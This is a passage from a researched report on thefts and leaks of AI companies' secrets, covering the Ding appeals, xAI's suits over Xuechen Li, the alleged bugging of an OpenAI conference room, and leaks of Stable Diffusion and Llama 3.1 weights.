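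MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, complained that it had received no warning and said it hoped the sanctions would be lifted. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the indictments, according to which Ding signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in exchange for capital. Both accounts might be true if the affiliate made the agreement separately or the money was never paid. No court has ruled on the matter, and Ding's conviction does not establish that anyone at MiraclePlus knew he had taken documents from Google.

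China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the US sanctions on 20 October and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The ministry said China's progress in AI came from the country's own research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Two appeals

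By 20 October the case was heading to the appeals court. The Justice Department is challenging Ding's acquittal on the espionage counts, the Associated Press reports, and Ding is appealing his theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors normally cannot appeal an acquittal, but they can when a judge has set aside a jury's guilty verdict, because an appeals court can restore the verdict without a second trial. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding. But the appeals court normally decides for itself whether any rational jury could have convicted, and it must read the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, which helps the government. The government's main difficulty is still the time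 between the uploads and the first evidence of Ding's interest in the Chinese state.

If the government wins its appeal, Ding could face a new sentencing hearing on the espionage counts. If he wins his, the court could order a new trial or acquit him of theft as well. Until the court rules, he remains convicted of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and acquitted of seven counts of economic espionage.

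## xAI, Xuechen Li and the suit against OpenAI

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had helped develop its chatbot, Grok. It accused Li, who had just resigned and was about to join OpenAI, of copying confidential files to a private account. xAI says it found the copying in its own security logs 17 days after it happened. It sued OpenAI in September. Rita Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard both cases, quickly imposed restrictions on Li. She dismissed the suit against OpenAI twice, because xAI had given too little reason to think that OpenAI had sought, received or used anything Li took.

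Neither case has gone to trial as far as is publicly known, so most of the detail comes from each side's court filings.

### From the share sale to the lawsuit

xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against Li describes him as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He joined in February 2024, the year he earned a doctorate from Stanford, and worked with components from every part of the software behind Grok. His pay included shares, and in the summer of 2025 xAI twice arranged for him to sell some of them. Li asked for the second sale, and xAI says it agreed because it wanted to keep him.

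| Date in 2025 | Events according to xAI | Days after the copying |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Li receives more than $4.7 million for shares | – |
| 25 July | Li receives another $2.2 million and copies files from his work laptop | 0 |
| 28 July | Li resigns, having accepted a job at OpenAI | 3 |
| 1 August | Li's last day; he signs a statement that he has returned everything | 7 |
| 11 August | xAI discovers the copying and sends Li a demand letter | 17 |
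| 14–15 August | Li meets xAI's lawyers and makes a written admission | 20–21 |
| 18 August | Li agrees to let experts examine his devices and accounts | 24 |
| 19 August | Li's planned first day at OpenAI | 25 |
| 28 August | xAI sues Li | 34 |

xAI emphasises that Li copied the files on the day the last of the roughly $7 million arrived. The timing is weak evidence of a planned theft, since anyone who intends to leave a private company has a good reason to sell shares first. His alleged efforts to hide the copying are more incriminating. According to xAI, he renamed and compressed the files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs.

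Renaming a file can get it past a filter that looks for particular names. Compressing it changes the stored bytes, so a scanner that looks for familiar passages of code may not recognise it. Neither step hides that a laptop has sent data to an outside account.

### A routine review of the logs

xAI says it discovered the copying during "a routine review of logs" from security software meant to detect and block unauthorised transfers of data out of the company. The software evidently did not prevent the upload. It had probably kept its records somewhere other than Li's laptop, or he might have deleted them with the rest.

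xAI does not say whether Li's resignation led anyone to look at his records, and another part of its complaint suggests it did not. xAI accuses Li of fraud over the statement he signed on 1 August, which it argues persuaded the company to let him leave "without any further investigation". If that is right, xAI did not check his uploads when he resigned, and would have found them even if he had stayed.

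By xAI's account, the case belongs under *found by the victim*. No copy had appeared in public, and nobody had seen a competitor using the material. But xAI had an interest in describing its monitoring as routine and effective, because its claim depended partly on having taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets. It also listed other protections, including staff training, background checks, disk encryption and a dedicated security team. xAI does not say in the complaint when the software first recorded the upload, or whether it produced an alert that nobody read for two weeks.

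### What Li is accused of taking

The complaint describes the files as including "cutting-edge AI technologies with features superior to those offered by ChatGPT", but doesn't list them or give their number or size. Some vagueness is normal, because a plaintiff that fully described its secrets in a public document would reveal them.

Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that xAI accused Li of stealing its "entire code base". The suit against OpenAI also concerns source code.

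xAI does not include model weights among the things it says Li took. It mentions weights only in a general list of what it protects as trade secrets. It therefore accuses him of taking the means to build and run Grok, but not a trained copy of the model. OpenAI already had the computing power needed to use such code.

xAI claimed that the material could save a competitor "billions in R&D dollars and years of engineering effort". That is hard to assess without knowing what the files contain, and it is probably an overestimate for OpenAI, which already had working code of its own. OpenAI could have gained only from the parts that xAI did better.

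### The admission and the missing password

Li hired a criminal defence lawyer after receiving the demand letter, and the lawyer accompanied him to both meetings. According to xAI, Li admitted there that he had intentionally taken its files and covered his tracks, and he gave the company a handwritten statement saying so. He let xAI hold two of his laptops and his phone for part of the negotiations, but did not let it examine their contents.

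Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Li admitted stealing the secrets to bring them to OpenAI. The complaint, however, paraphrases his handwritten statement instead of quoting it, and includes no explanation from him of why he took the files. His motive later mattered a great deal to the case against OpenAI.

On 18 August Li signed an agreement that allowed experts to copy his devices and accounts and search them for xAI's information. xAI then found that he had not supplied the password for the account where he had uploaded the files. He had changed that password on 11 August, after receiving the demand letter. When it examined his devices, xAI also found other accounts that he had not disclosed, some of which contained its material. His lawyers replied that he did not remember the password or the accounts.

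xAI treats this as further deceit, and forgetting a password within a week does sound unlikely. It is less clear how serious the additional material was. xAI described the contents of these other accounts as only "potentially" confidential.

Li has said little publicly about the suit. He did not immediately reply to Bloomberg Law's questions, and his position is known mainly from what his lawyers told xAI and the court.

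### The restraining order and the criminal inquiry

On 2 September Lin granted a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure to prevent harm while a court considers a case. Li's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the judge would issue one. Lin found xAI's evidence sufficient for the order but did not find Li liable for anything.

Lin signed the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which gave Li three business days to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. It also required him to answer xAI's questions under oath and forbade him to use, share or destroy the files. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing to them from the old ones.

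Lin also barred Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI or any other competitor, and from discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. The order prevented him from taking any remaining files to a job at OpenAI, and it gave xAI considerable influence over when he could resume his career.

The criminal inquiry complicated these demands. According to Bloomberg Law, Li's lawyer warned that parts of the order might infringe his Fifth Amendment right not to incriminate himself, and that others might require access to electronics already seized, presumably by investigators. Lin gave Li until the next day to identify anything he refused to do on Fifth Amendment grounds, and asked both sides for written arguments. The ban on working for competitors did not appear to her to raise this problem, since obeying it would not require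 Li to reveal anything.

The order was due to expire on 7 October 2025 unless Lin extended it. It is unclear whether she replaced it with a longer injunction. No final judgment or criminal charge against Li is publicly known.

### Checks on departing staff

A company can check departing employees for theft more carefully than it can check its whole workforce. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees and 15% leave each year. A security team could examine three months of uploads for each of those 300 people, or about six people a week. Watching all 2,000 as closely would take far more work and produce many false alarms, because engineers constantly move files for legitimate reasons.

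Such a check might have caught Li two weeks earlier. According to xAI, he made the upload three days before he resigned and remained an employee for four days after resigning. The company could have questioned him while it still controlled his access and before he signed the false statement.

The check works less well when an employee copies files long before leaving. A three-month search would have missed Linwei Ding's main uploads, which ended almost eight months before he resigned from Google. The check also depends on the company having a record of the transfer, and someone who photographs a screen may leave no trace in the upload logs.

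Many companies ask departing employees to sign a statement that they have returned everything. xAI's version required employees to search for its documents, give the company a copy of anything on their personal devices, delete what remained, and let the company verify the deletion. Signing won't expose an employee who is willing to lie, but the signed statement can strengthen a later lawsuit. Two of xAI's five claims against Li depend on the statement he signed. Refusing to sign is poor evidence of theft, since an employee may object to the terms or be angry with the company.

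### The accusations against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI on 24 September 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025), it accused OpenAI of hiring at least eight xAI employees to gain access to its secrets. The complaint, quoted in Sherwood News' *Musk's xAI sues OpenAI alleging theft of trade secrets*, named Li, another early engineer called Jimmy Fraiture and an unnamed "senior finance executive" as people OpenAI had induced to steal.

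xAI made some of its central allegations against OpenAI "on information and belief", meaning that it believed them to be true but did not know them directly. It alleged on this basis that Li had disclosed confidential information in an interview presentation to OpenAI on 13 July, 12 days before he copied the files. It also alleged that on 24 July an OpenAI recruiter, Tifa Chen, messaged Li on Signal about a link that xAI believed led to cloud storage. Li uploaded the source code the next day, but xAI said in its complaint that he sent it to his own cloud account.

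Fraiture allegedly used AirDrop, Apple's feature for sending files wirelessly between nearby devices, to copy source code and other confidential material to a personal device on 31 July, after accepting a job at OpenAI. xAI believed that he kept the code for at least a few weeks, then deleted it during garden leave, when a departing employee is paid but does not work. He started at OpenAI on 2 September.

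OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) summarises these allegations but does not explain how xAI learned of the AirDrop transfer. xAI gave a precise date and method, which suggests that Fraiture's work laptop had kept a record of it. xAI also complained that he was not forthcoming about what he had downloaded, so it had probably questioned him. Finding Li's upload on 11 August may have led xAI to examine other employees who left, but this is a guess. The discovery probably belongs under *found by the victim*, because the copied code is not known to have surfaced anywhere else.

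The accusations against the other employees were weaker. Dataconomy reports that Lin later considered allegations that two people had kept work chats on their devices, one had refused to sign a statement about confidential information, and another had tried and failed to reach xAI data on hiring and data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI could have learned of the refusal directly. It would need access records to know about the failed attempt, but it is unclear how xAI detected either the attempt or the retained chats.

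The finance executive was apparently the one who refused to sign. xAI cited this refusal, a rude email, and his new job at OpenAI, which involved data centres. It did not allege that he had downloaded anything.

### OpenAI's defence

In its answer to the suit, OpenAI (2025) denied any part in the copying. It wrote that it had not asked Li to take the code, that he had never passed it on, and that he had not told OpenAI he had it. Li never joined the company.

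It also reproduced the recruiter's emails and the contents of the linked folder, which were ordinary documents about pay and benefits. OpenAI said Li had no permission to upload files to the folder. This is a good answer to the suggestion that Chen had given Li somewhere to send stolen code. It does not rule out a transfer by another route, but xAI had not identified one.

The filings leave some doubt about when OpenAI offered Li the job. In its motion, OpenAI first says xAI alleges that Li downloaded the code after accepting an offer, but later says xAI alleges that OpenAI made the offer only after he took the code. OpenAI's account of the recruiting emails fits the second order slightly better, because the link of 24 July came before any offer, and another link came with the offer "a few days later". An offer made after the copying could have been a reward for theft, or the result of ordinary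 recruitment that happened to conclude that week.

On the other hires, OpenAI argued that people who know a competitor's secrets are still allowed to change jobs. It said the finance executive had not spoken to anyone at OpenAI until several weeks after leaving xAI, and had resigned because he would not tolerate unlawful activity he had observed there. OpenAI also said that xAI had its employees use personal messaging apps for work and sometimes kept sending information to their devices after they had left, which could innocently explain the chats xAI accused them of retaining.

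OpenAI says it tells recruits that it does not want other companies' confidential information and requires them to promise not to bring any. This promise has the same weakness as the statement Li signed for xAI, but requiring it is evidence that OpenAI did not openly invite theft.

OpenAI also accused Musk of using the suit to harass it and discourage xAI's employees from leaving. As evidence, it said that it had repeatedly asked xAI for details of the missing information so that it could check its own systems, but that xAI had ignored the requests and had not sought an emergency order against OpenAI. These are reasonable grounds for doubting how urgent xAI thought the danger was, though its claim could still be sound even if its motive for suing was weak.

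### The first dismissal

When a defendant asks a court to dismiss a suit at this stage, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a plausible claim. The judge does not have to accept bare conclusions, such as an assertion that a company "encouraged" a theft. The judge in xAI's suit therefore did not have to decide whether Li or Fraiture had copied anything.

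Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets owners of trade secrets sue, xAI had to connect OpenAI itself with the wrongdoing. It could do so in several ways:

- OpenAI acquired the secrets while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had obtained them improperly.
- OpenAI disclosed or used the secrets without permission.
- OpenAI's employees used the secrets in their work, making it responsible as their employer.
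- OpenAI induced xAI's employees to steal them.

OpenAI could not be responsible for Li's actions as his employer, because he had never worked there. Fraiture had worked at OpenAI, but by xAI's own account he no longer had the code when he started. As for inducement, both men had been talking to a recruiter when they allegedly copied files, but xAI did not allege that the recruiter had told them to copy anything.

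Lin told the parties before a hearing on 3 February 2026 that she was inclined to dismiss the suit but let xAI revise it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing*. She dismissed it on those terms on 24 February, after xAI had already amended its original complaint once. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote in the 15-page order, quoted in Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*. She added that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", but they were not the defendants.

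Eight people leaving for the same competitor is little evidence of theft, though it may look like a coordinated raid, because a rival offering better pay or prospects would attract the same people. Mondaq's *xAI v. OpenAI motion to dismiss granted* places the ruling among cases in which courts refused to infer that a company had used secrets merely because it hired a competitor's staff for similar jobs.

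This approach can be demanding. In *Alert Enterprise v. Rana*, one of the precedents OpenAI cited, an employee had allegedly conspired with a competitor's chief executive, downloaded thousands of files and still had them when he joined the competitor. The court nevertheless dismissed the claim against the competitor, because the allegations did not support the conclusion that he had used the files after he started there.

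Lin had let a claim past this stage on stronger allegations in *Flexport v. Freightmate AI*, a July 2025 case that OpenAI distinguished from its own. According to OpenAI's summary, the former employee in that case allegedly kept the source code, and his new company launched a product with similar functions unusually quickly. xAI alleged no comparable product.

### Why use is harder to prove than copying

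Copying usually leaves evidence on the victim's systems. xAI could find Li's upload in its logs without OpenAI's help. Any evidence that OpenAI used the copied material would be in OpenAI's code repositories, internal messages and training records, which xAI could not search on its own.

Even full access might not settle the question. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says AI systems are so complex that it may be impossible to tell whether a particular piece of stolen code contributed to a particular ability. Copied passages or shared programming errors would be good evidence. But an engineer could learn from the stolen code that a certain training method works, then write a new program that uses it. The resulting model would show no obvious sign of where the idea came from.

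The tests that connected Mistral's leaked model with Llama 2 would not help either, because a model trained from scratch with stolen code would have weights of its own.

Courts can order a defendant to produce internal records, but normally only after a claim has survived a motion to dismiss. xAI needed evidence to sustain its suit, but might have been able to get that evidence only through the suit itself. If courts lowered the requirement, any company that lost several engineers to a competitor could demand to inspect the competitor's code, and might learn valuable secrets from it.

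xAI did have another source of evidence. Lin's order of September 2025 required Li to answer questions and surrender his devices, which might have shown whether he had sent anything to OpenAI. His Fifth Amendment objections may have limited what xAI learned. In March 2026 it asked Lin to pause the OpenAI suit for six months while it investigated. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026), she refused, saying the company should have investigated sufficiently before suing, and left it with a deadline of 17 March to revise its complaint.

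### The recruiting presentation and the second dismissal

The revised complaint focused on the presentation Li allegedly gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It was xAI's only allegation that Li had disclosed its information directly to OpenAI. OpenAI had earlier denied that the presentation took place.

Lin dismissed the suit again on 15 June 2026. xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that she reasoned that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

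Interviewers for most technical jobs ask candidates what they have built. A candidate can usually answer by describing general skills or published work, and the interviewer may not be able to tell that a particular detail is secret. The case would have been different if an OpenAI engineer had asked for xAI's unpublished training settings, or had kept asking after Li said they were confidential. The law also covers a company that had "reason to know" it was receiving stolen secrets, so an employer cannot protect itself simply by never asking where information came from. But xAI still needed facts suggesting that someone at OpenAI should have realised the information was stolen.

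This time Lin dismissed the suit with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again, and called it "futile" to continue. The case ended before OpenAI had to produce evidence, and the ruling did not determine whether OpenAI ever received xAI's information. It also did not clear Li of the accusations in the separate suit against him.

xAI could have asked the Ninth Circuit to review the decision. A losing party normally has 30 days from the judgment to appeal, but Law360's *X.AI Corp. et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al* lists nothing after the June dismissal, and no appeal is publicly known.

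## The recording device found at OpenAI in 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in one of the company's San Francisco conference rooms, where executives held confidential meetings. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, and prosecutors accuse him of planting the recorder. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. But in November prosecutors said they had found dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings and conversations on his computer, many of them about possible trade secrets.

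Alfozan's trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, so no jury has yet considered the evidence. Most of the details of the case come from prosecutors' filings.

### Secrets that leave as speech

Staff at an AI developer discuss its secrets aloud as well as storing them in files. In one meeting they might explain why a training run failed, which method they will try next and when they expect to release the result. RAND has remarked that a model's architecture can leave in an engineer's mind, but an engineer can take only what they know. A hidden recorder can also capture meetings that the engineer never attended.

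File access logs don't detect the use of a recording device, because nobody opens a file. Google and xAI could trace their employees' copying because the files had left through company networks or laptops. Someone who takes a recorder home and copies the audio to a private computer may never send anything through the employer's systems.

The recordings are also small. At 32 kilobits per second, which is enough for clear speech, an hour of audio takes 14.4 MB, roughly a thousandth the size of the smallest LLaMA model. A transcript of the same hour, at 150 words a minute, would be about 9,000 words, or about 54 kB.

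A competitor would usually gain less from a recording than from a set of weights, because people in meetings speak loosely and skip details that everyone present already knows. But they also mention plans and failed experiments that nobody has written down. According to the complaint, as summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), meetings in this room frequently covered proprietary research, product plans, OpenAI's technical progress and its dealings with governments.

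### How staff found the device

OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the recorder on or about 28 September, two days before staff found it. It is unclear whether staff were looking for it. The US Department of Justice credits "OpenAI personnel" with the discovery, while the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* reports that the company's security team found it. The newspaper's account makes a routine security sweep somewhat more likely, but a technician working on the television could also have noticed something odd and called security.

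The answer would show whether OpenAI had a repeatable method or was lucky. A regular inspection finds only what is in the room at the time. Suppose a company checks a room once a week, and somebody leaves a recorder there for two days at a time. Each placement has a 2 in 7 chance, or about 29%, of coinciding with an inspection. Over ten placements at unrelated times, the chance that at least one coincides rises to about 97%. Inspections would not catch a person who records on a phone and carries it out.

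### From the device to a suspect

The recorder behind the television was not linked to any account, so OpenAI had to work out separately who had put it there. When someone copies a file, a log entry usually shows which account was used.

According to the Greek news site Dnews, which credits the BBC, OpenAI said it had used its own AI models to understand the device and its origin, and to establish that a particular employee had placed it a few days earlier. It is unclear what the models contributed, and OpenAI did not answer the Los Angeles Times' requests for more information. The models may have helped staff analyse the device's software or search office records. OpenAI's statement also promoted its product, and much of the evidence in the complaint is more conventional.

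According to the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, Alfozan used an AI productivity tool in the weeks before the discovery, between 17 August and 16 September, to look into meeting rooms. He allegedly asked where outside partners usually met OpenAI staff and requested a list of the day's meetings in a particular room. Someone also used a chatbot account associated with his wife to ask about building a recorder and accessing it remotely. Security cameras filmed him eight times in September near the conference room, which only executives and their assistants could book.

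Walking near a conference room eight times in a month is weak evidence in a shared office. The questions about meetings are more suspicious, since he had no authority to attend meetings in that room. The chatbot questions could be even more incriminating, but the account was associated with his wife, so prosecutors may have to prove who typed them.

There is no footage of the installation because the room had no camera in late September. One was in place by early October, and on 5 October it filmed Alfozan apparently checking behind the television. According to a photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), footage from that day shows him planting a recorder. It cannot show him first planting the recorder behind the television, because staff had found that device five days earlier.

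The same day, according to prosecutors, he left a bag unattended elsewhere in the building. Security staff opened it and found his wallet and identity card, along with a second recorder similar to the first. The bag connects him to the devices much more directly than his visits to the corridor do. It is unclear whether OpenAI already suspected him or identified him only because he returned to the room.

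OpenAI fired Alfozan on the day of his arrest. The public learned of the case on 13 October, when the court unsealed the complaint. Staff had found the device 13 days earlier.

### What investigators found on his computer

OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the first recorder. The device's contents were encrypted, so it may still have made recordings.

Investigators had more success with Alfozan's own devices. In a filing of 23 November, quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said his personal computer held hundreds of audio files, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". Some had AI-generated transcripts. According to the filing, he had sorted the material by date, renamed it by subject and apparently uploaded at least some recordings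 to Dropbox. His phone contained a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

At a hearing the next day, prosecutor Nick Parker said there were 540 recordings in total, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Only dozens of them allegedly came from OpenAI. At least one of those involved representatives of a foreign government, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

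If OpenAI was right that someone installed the recording device around 28 September, it cannot have made the earlier September recordings from that position. Alfozan may have placed it or another recorder there earlier, or used a phone. Prosecutors are not known to have explained which device made which recording.

OpenAI made its statement about weights, code and customer data in October, before prosecutors disclosed the recordings. The recordings do not contradict the statement, because it did not cover conversations or business documents. It also referred to "inappropriately accessing" material, which does not establish how much source code Alfozan could read as part of his job.

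The device belongs under *found by the victim* because staff discovered it before any recording had surfaced elsewhere. OpenAI's security did less well with the earlier recordings, which apparently went unnoticed for up to four weeks and became known through the criminal investigation that followed. If staff had not looked behind the television, OpenAI might never have learned of them.

### A charge of eavesdropping

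The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan with intercepting oral communications, not with trade secret theft or economic espionage, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

The original complaint accused Alfozan of "using or endeavoring to use" a device to intercept conversations. That wording covers unsuccessful attempts, which made the charge suitable in October, when investigators had recovered nothing from the recorder. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets, or that he meant anyone to profit from them. But federal law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, so it matters whether he took part in the ones he recorded. Prosecutors have said that he recorded many meetings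 that he "had no authority to, and did not, attend".

Prosecutors changed their position on trade secrets during November. About a week before the 24 November hearing, they told the court they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had stolen trade secrets, engaged in espionage or acted for a foreign government. His lawyer cited this statement in a request for his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the request wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. At the hearing, Parker said they had "certainly" found evidence of trade-secret material on his computer.

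Investigators may have listened to more of the recordings between the two statements. Both statements can also be true, because possessing secret material does not prove the intent required for theft of trade secrets.

### The Saudi contacts

Alfozan is a Saudi national who studied at MIT, worked at Meta for five years and became a permanent US resident in 2020. FBI director Kash Patel and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, presented his arrest as a matter of national security. The charge does not include an allegation that he worked for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors have raised his connections there mainly to argue that he might flee.

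According to Focal News, court records describe WhatsApp messages in which he discussed Saudi Arabia's AI initiatives with a member of its royal family. He also communicated with representatives of the Saudi communications ministry. In May 2026 the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, and he allegedly answered "100", slang for complete agreement. In their filing of 23 November, prosecutors said he was in frequent contact with people affiliated with the Saudi government while he was recording meetings.

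The overlap gives investigators good reason to ask whether he shared anything with them. But he also had open professional ties to the kingdom. The Los Angeles Times found him listed as a venture partner at an investment firm in Riyadh. He had also said on a podcast that he hoped to build expertise in the United States and eventually return home, as he said the crown prince had advised him to do in 2016. The message about being needed in Saudi Arabia would fit an ordinary conversation about such a move.

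Prosecutors are not known to have alleged that he gave a recording to anyone. Someone might upload audio to Dropbox to share it or to keep a private backup.

Alfozan denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. David Rizk, one of his lawyers, wrote in November that Alfozan had "no special or covert ties to the Saudi government" and had let investigators examine his phone. Another lawyer, William Pernik, had earlier called the allegations out of character and urged people not to make assumptions based on Alfozan's nationality.

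### Detention and release

On 19 October magistrate judge Alex Tse ordered Alfozan held without bail. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that Tse found a "significant" risk that Alfozan would not appear in court. Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia with his wife and another family member. Pernik said Alfozan had booked the trip before the investigation became an issue, and denied that Alfozan would flee.

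Tse was also concerned that the Saudi government had offered to pay a "possibly limitless" share of the bail. Bail encourages defendants to return because they, or people close to them, lose money if they don't, but that incentive largely disappears if a government will cover any sum. Prosecutors also alleged that a Saudi military official had bought the business-class tickets on which Alfozan's wife and infant son left in October, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026).

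By November, prosecutors had still not filed a more serious charge against Alfozan. Vince Chhabria, the district judge who had thrown out Linwei Ding's espionage convictions in August, questioned whether Alfozan should stay in custody unless prosecutors disclosed evidence that might support such a charge.

On 24 November Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said. Alfozan had to pay $500,000 himself, and three long-time friends guaranteed the rest. He also had to wear a GPS ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California.

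The next day, the government asked the court to return him to custody, arguing that his Saudi connections still gave him an incentive to leave. His lawyer said he was complying with the terms of his release. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December, but the outcome is unclear. The defence also planned to ask for a later trial date.

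## Shorter cases that complete the record

Much less is publicly known about most other known losses than about the Alfozan case. Two of the six cases below involve model weights. One case led to criminal charges against three engineers. As far as is publicly known, each has either denied the charges or not yet answered them in court. In another case, the company published its own source code by mistake.

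| Case | Did weights get out? | Was an insider involved? | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Yes | Probably, a researcher with early access | August 2022 |
| OpenAI's internal forum | No | No, as far as is known | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes, apparently | Unclear | July 2024 |
| Google's phone chips | No | Yes, according to prosecutors | February 2026 |
| Claude Code | No | No, a company error | March 2026 |
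| Claude Mythos Preview | No, only use of the model | Yes, reportedly a contractor's access | April 2026 |

### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, the image model NovelAI later built on, to researchers before releasing it to the public. According to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Hugging Face hosted the weights for researchers who got access, and a public release would follow soon. The public release came on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*).

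By then the model was already on 4chan. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* describes users there making pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with a leaked copy, and dates the incident to 17 August, five days before the public release. That may be the date of the deepfakes, so the leak could have happened slightly earlier. ActuIA, a French AI publication, also reports that the model leaked before its release and that 4chan users generated nude images with it.

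The best evidence of the source is Emad Mostaque's later remark that the weights leaked after Stability AI gave them to academics. This suggests that the leaker was a recipient or someone with access to a recipient's copy, but nobody has been publicly identified. It is also unclear who at Stability AI noticed the leak, or when. The case belongs under *exposed by publication* because there is no sign that the company knew before the files spread.

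The leak did little lasting damage, because Stability AI was about to give the same model to anyone who wanted it. It also didn't remove a safeguard that the official version would have kept, since ActuIA reports that users could switch off the package's filter for offensive images. The company mainly lost the chance to act on researchers' findings before the public had the model, which is one purpose of releasing a model in stages. Six months later, Meta also relied on approved recipients to keep LLaMA from spreading, and that model leaked too.

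### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI's staff learned of the breach that April, and the New York Times made it public on 4 July 2024.

The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s internal AI details stolen in 2023 breach, NYT reports* (2024). They said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, so the theft apparently involved no weights. Like the meetings Alfozan allegedly recorded, the forum posts could still have been useful to a competitor, and posts are much easier to search than audio.

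*OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that executives announced the breach at a company-wide meeting and informed the board. They did not tell the public, on the grounds that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Slashdot's *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*, which summarises the newspaper's report, states that they also chose not to notify law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no ties to a government.

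The second decision is harder to defend than the first. A company can often identify which account an intruder used, but may have trouble telling a lone hacker from someone working for an intelligence service. The FBI might have recognised the methods or the internet addresses from other cases. OpenAI may have been right about the hacker, but it gave up a useful way of checking by keeping the matter to itself.

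Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager at OpenAI, wrote a memo to the board after the breach. Fortune (2024) reports that he thought the company was doing too little to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. His argument applied whoever the hacker was, because if one person without a state's resources could read the forum, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024 but told the newspaper that the memo was not the reason.

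No published account explains how OpenAI discovered the intrusion. Its security staff may have seen it in their logs, or the hacker or an outside researcher may have told them. *Found by the victim* is the most likely category, since nothing from the forum is known to have surfaced elsewhere before OpenAI told its staff. The breach might still be unknown outside the company if the two sources had kept quiet.

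### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, according to the licence published with Meta's *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024). Shortly before that, a copy of the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, reportedly appeared on 4chan. The evidence is weaker than for the other leaks because it comes from newsletters and technical blogs, and Meta is not known to have confirmed the leak.

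The reports disagree about the size of the files. GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* gives almost 820 GB, while NewBeeNLP, in *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta’s Newest LLM*, gives 763.84 GB. The difference probably comes from the units. Some software counts 1,073,741,824 bytes as a gigabyte instead of one billion:

763.84 × 1.073741824 ≈ 820

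A model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, so both figures are consistent with a complete copy. This supports the reports, although a hoaxer could have produced a file of the right size. Anyone who had kept the leaked copy could soon have compared it with Meta's official files.

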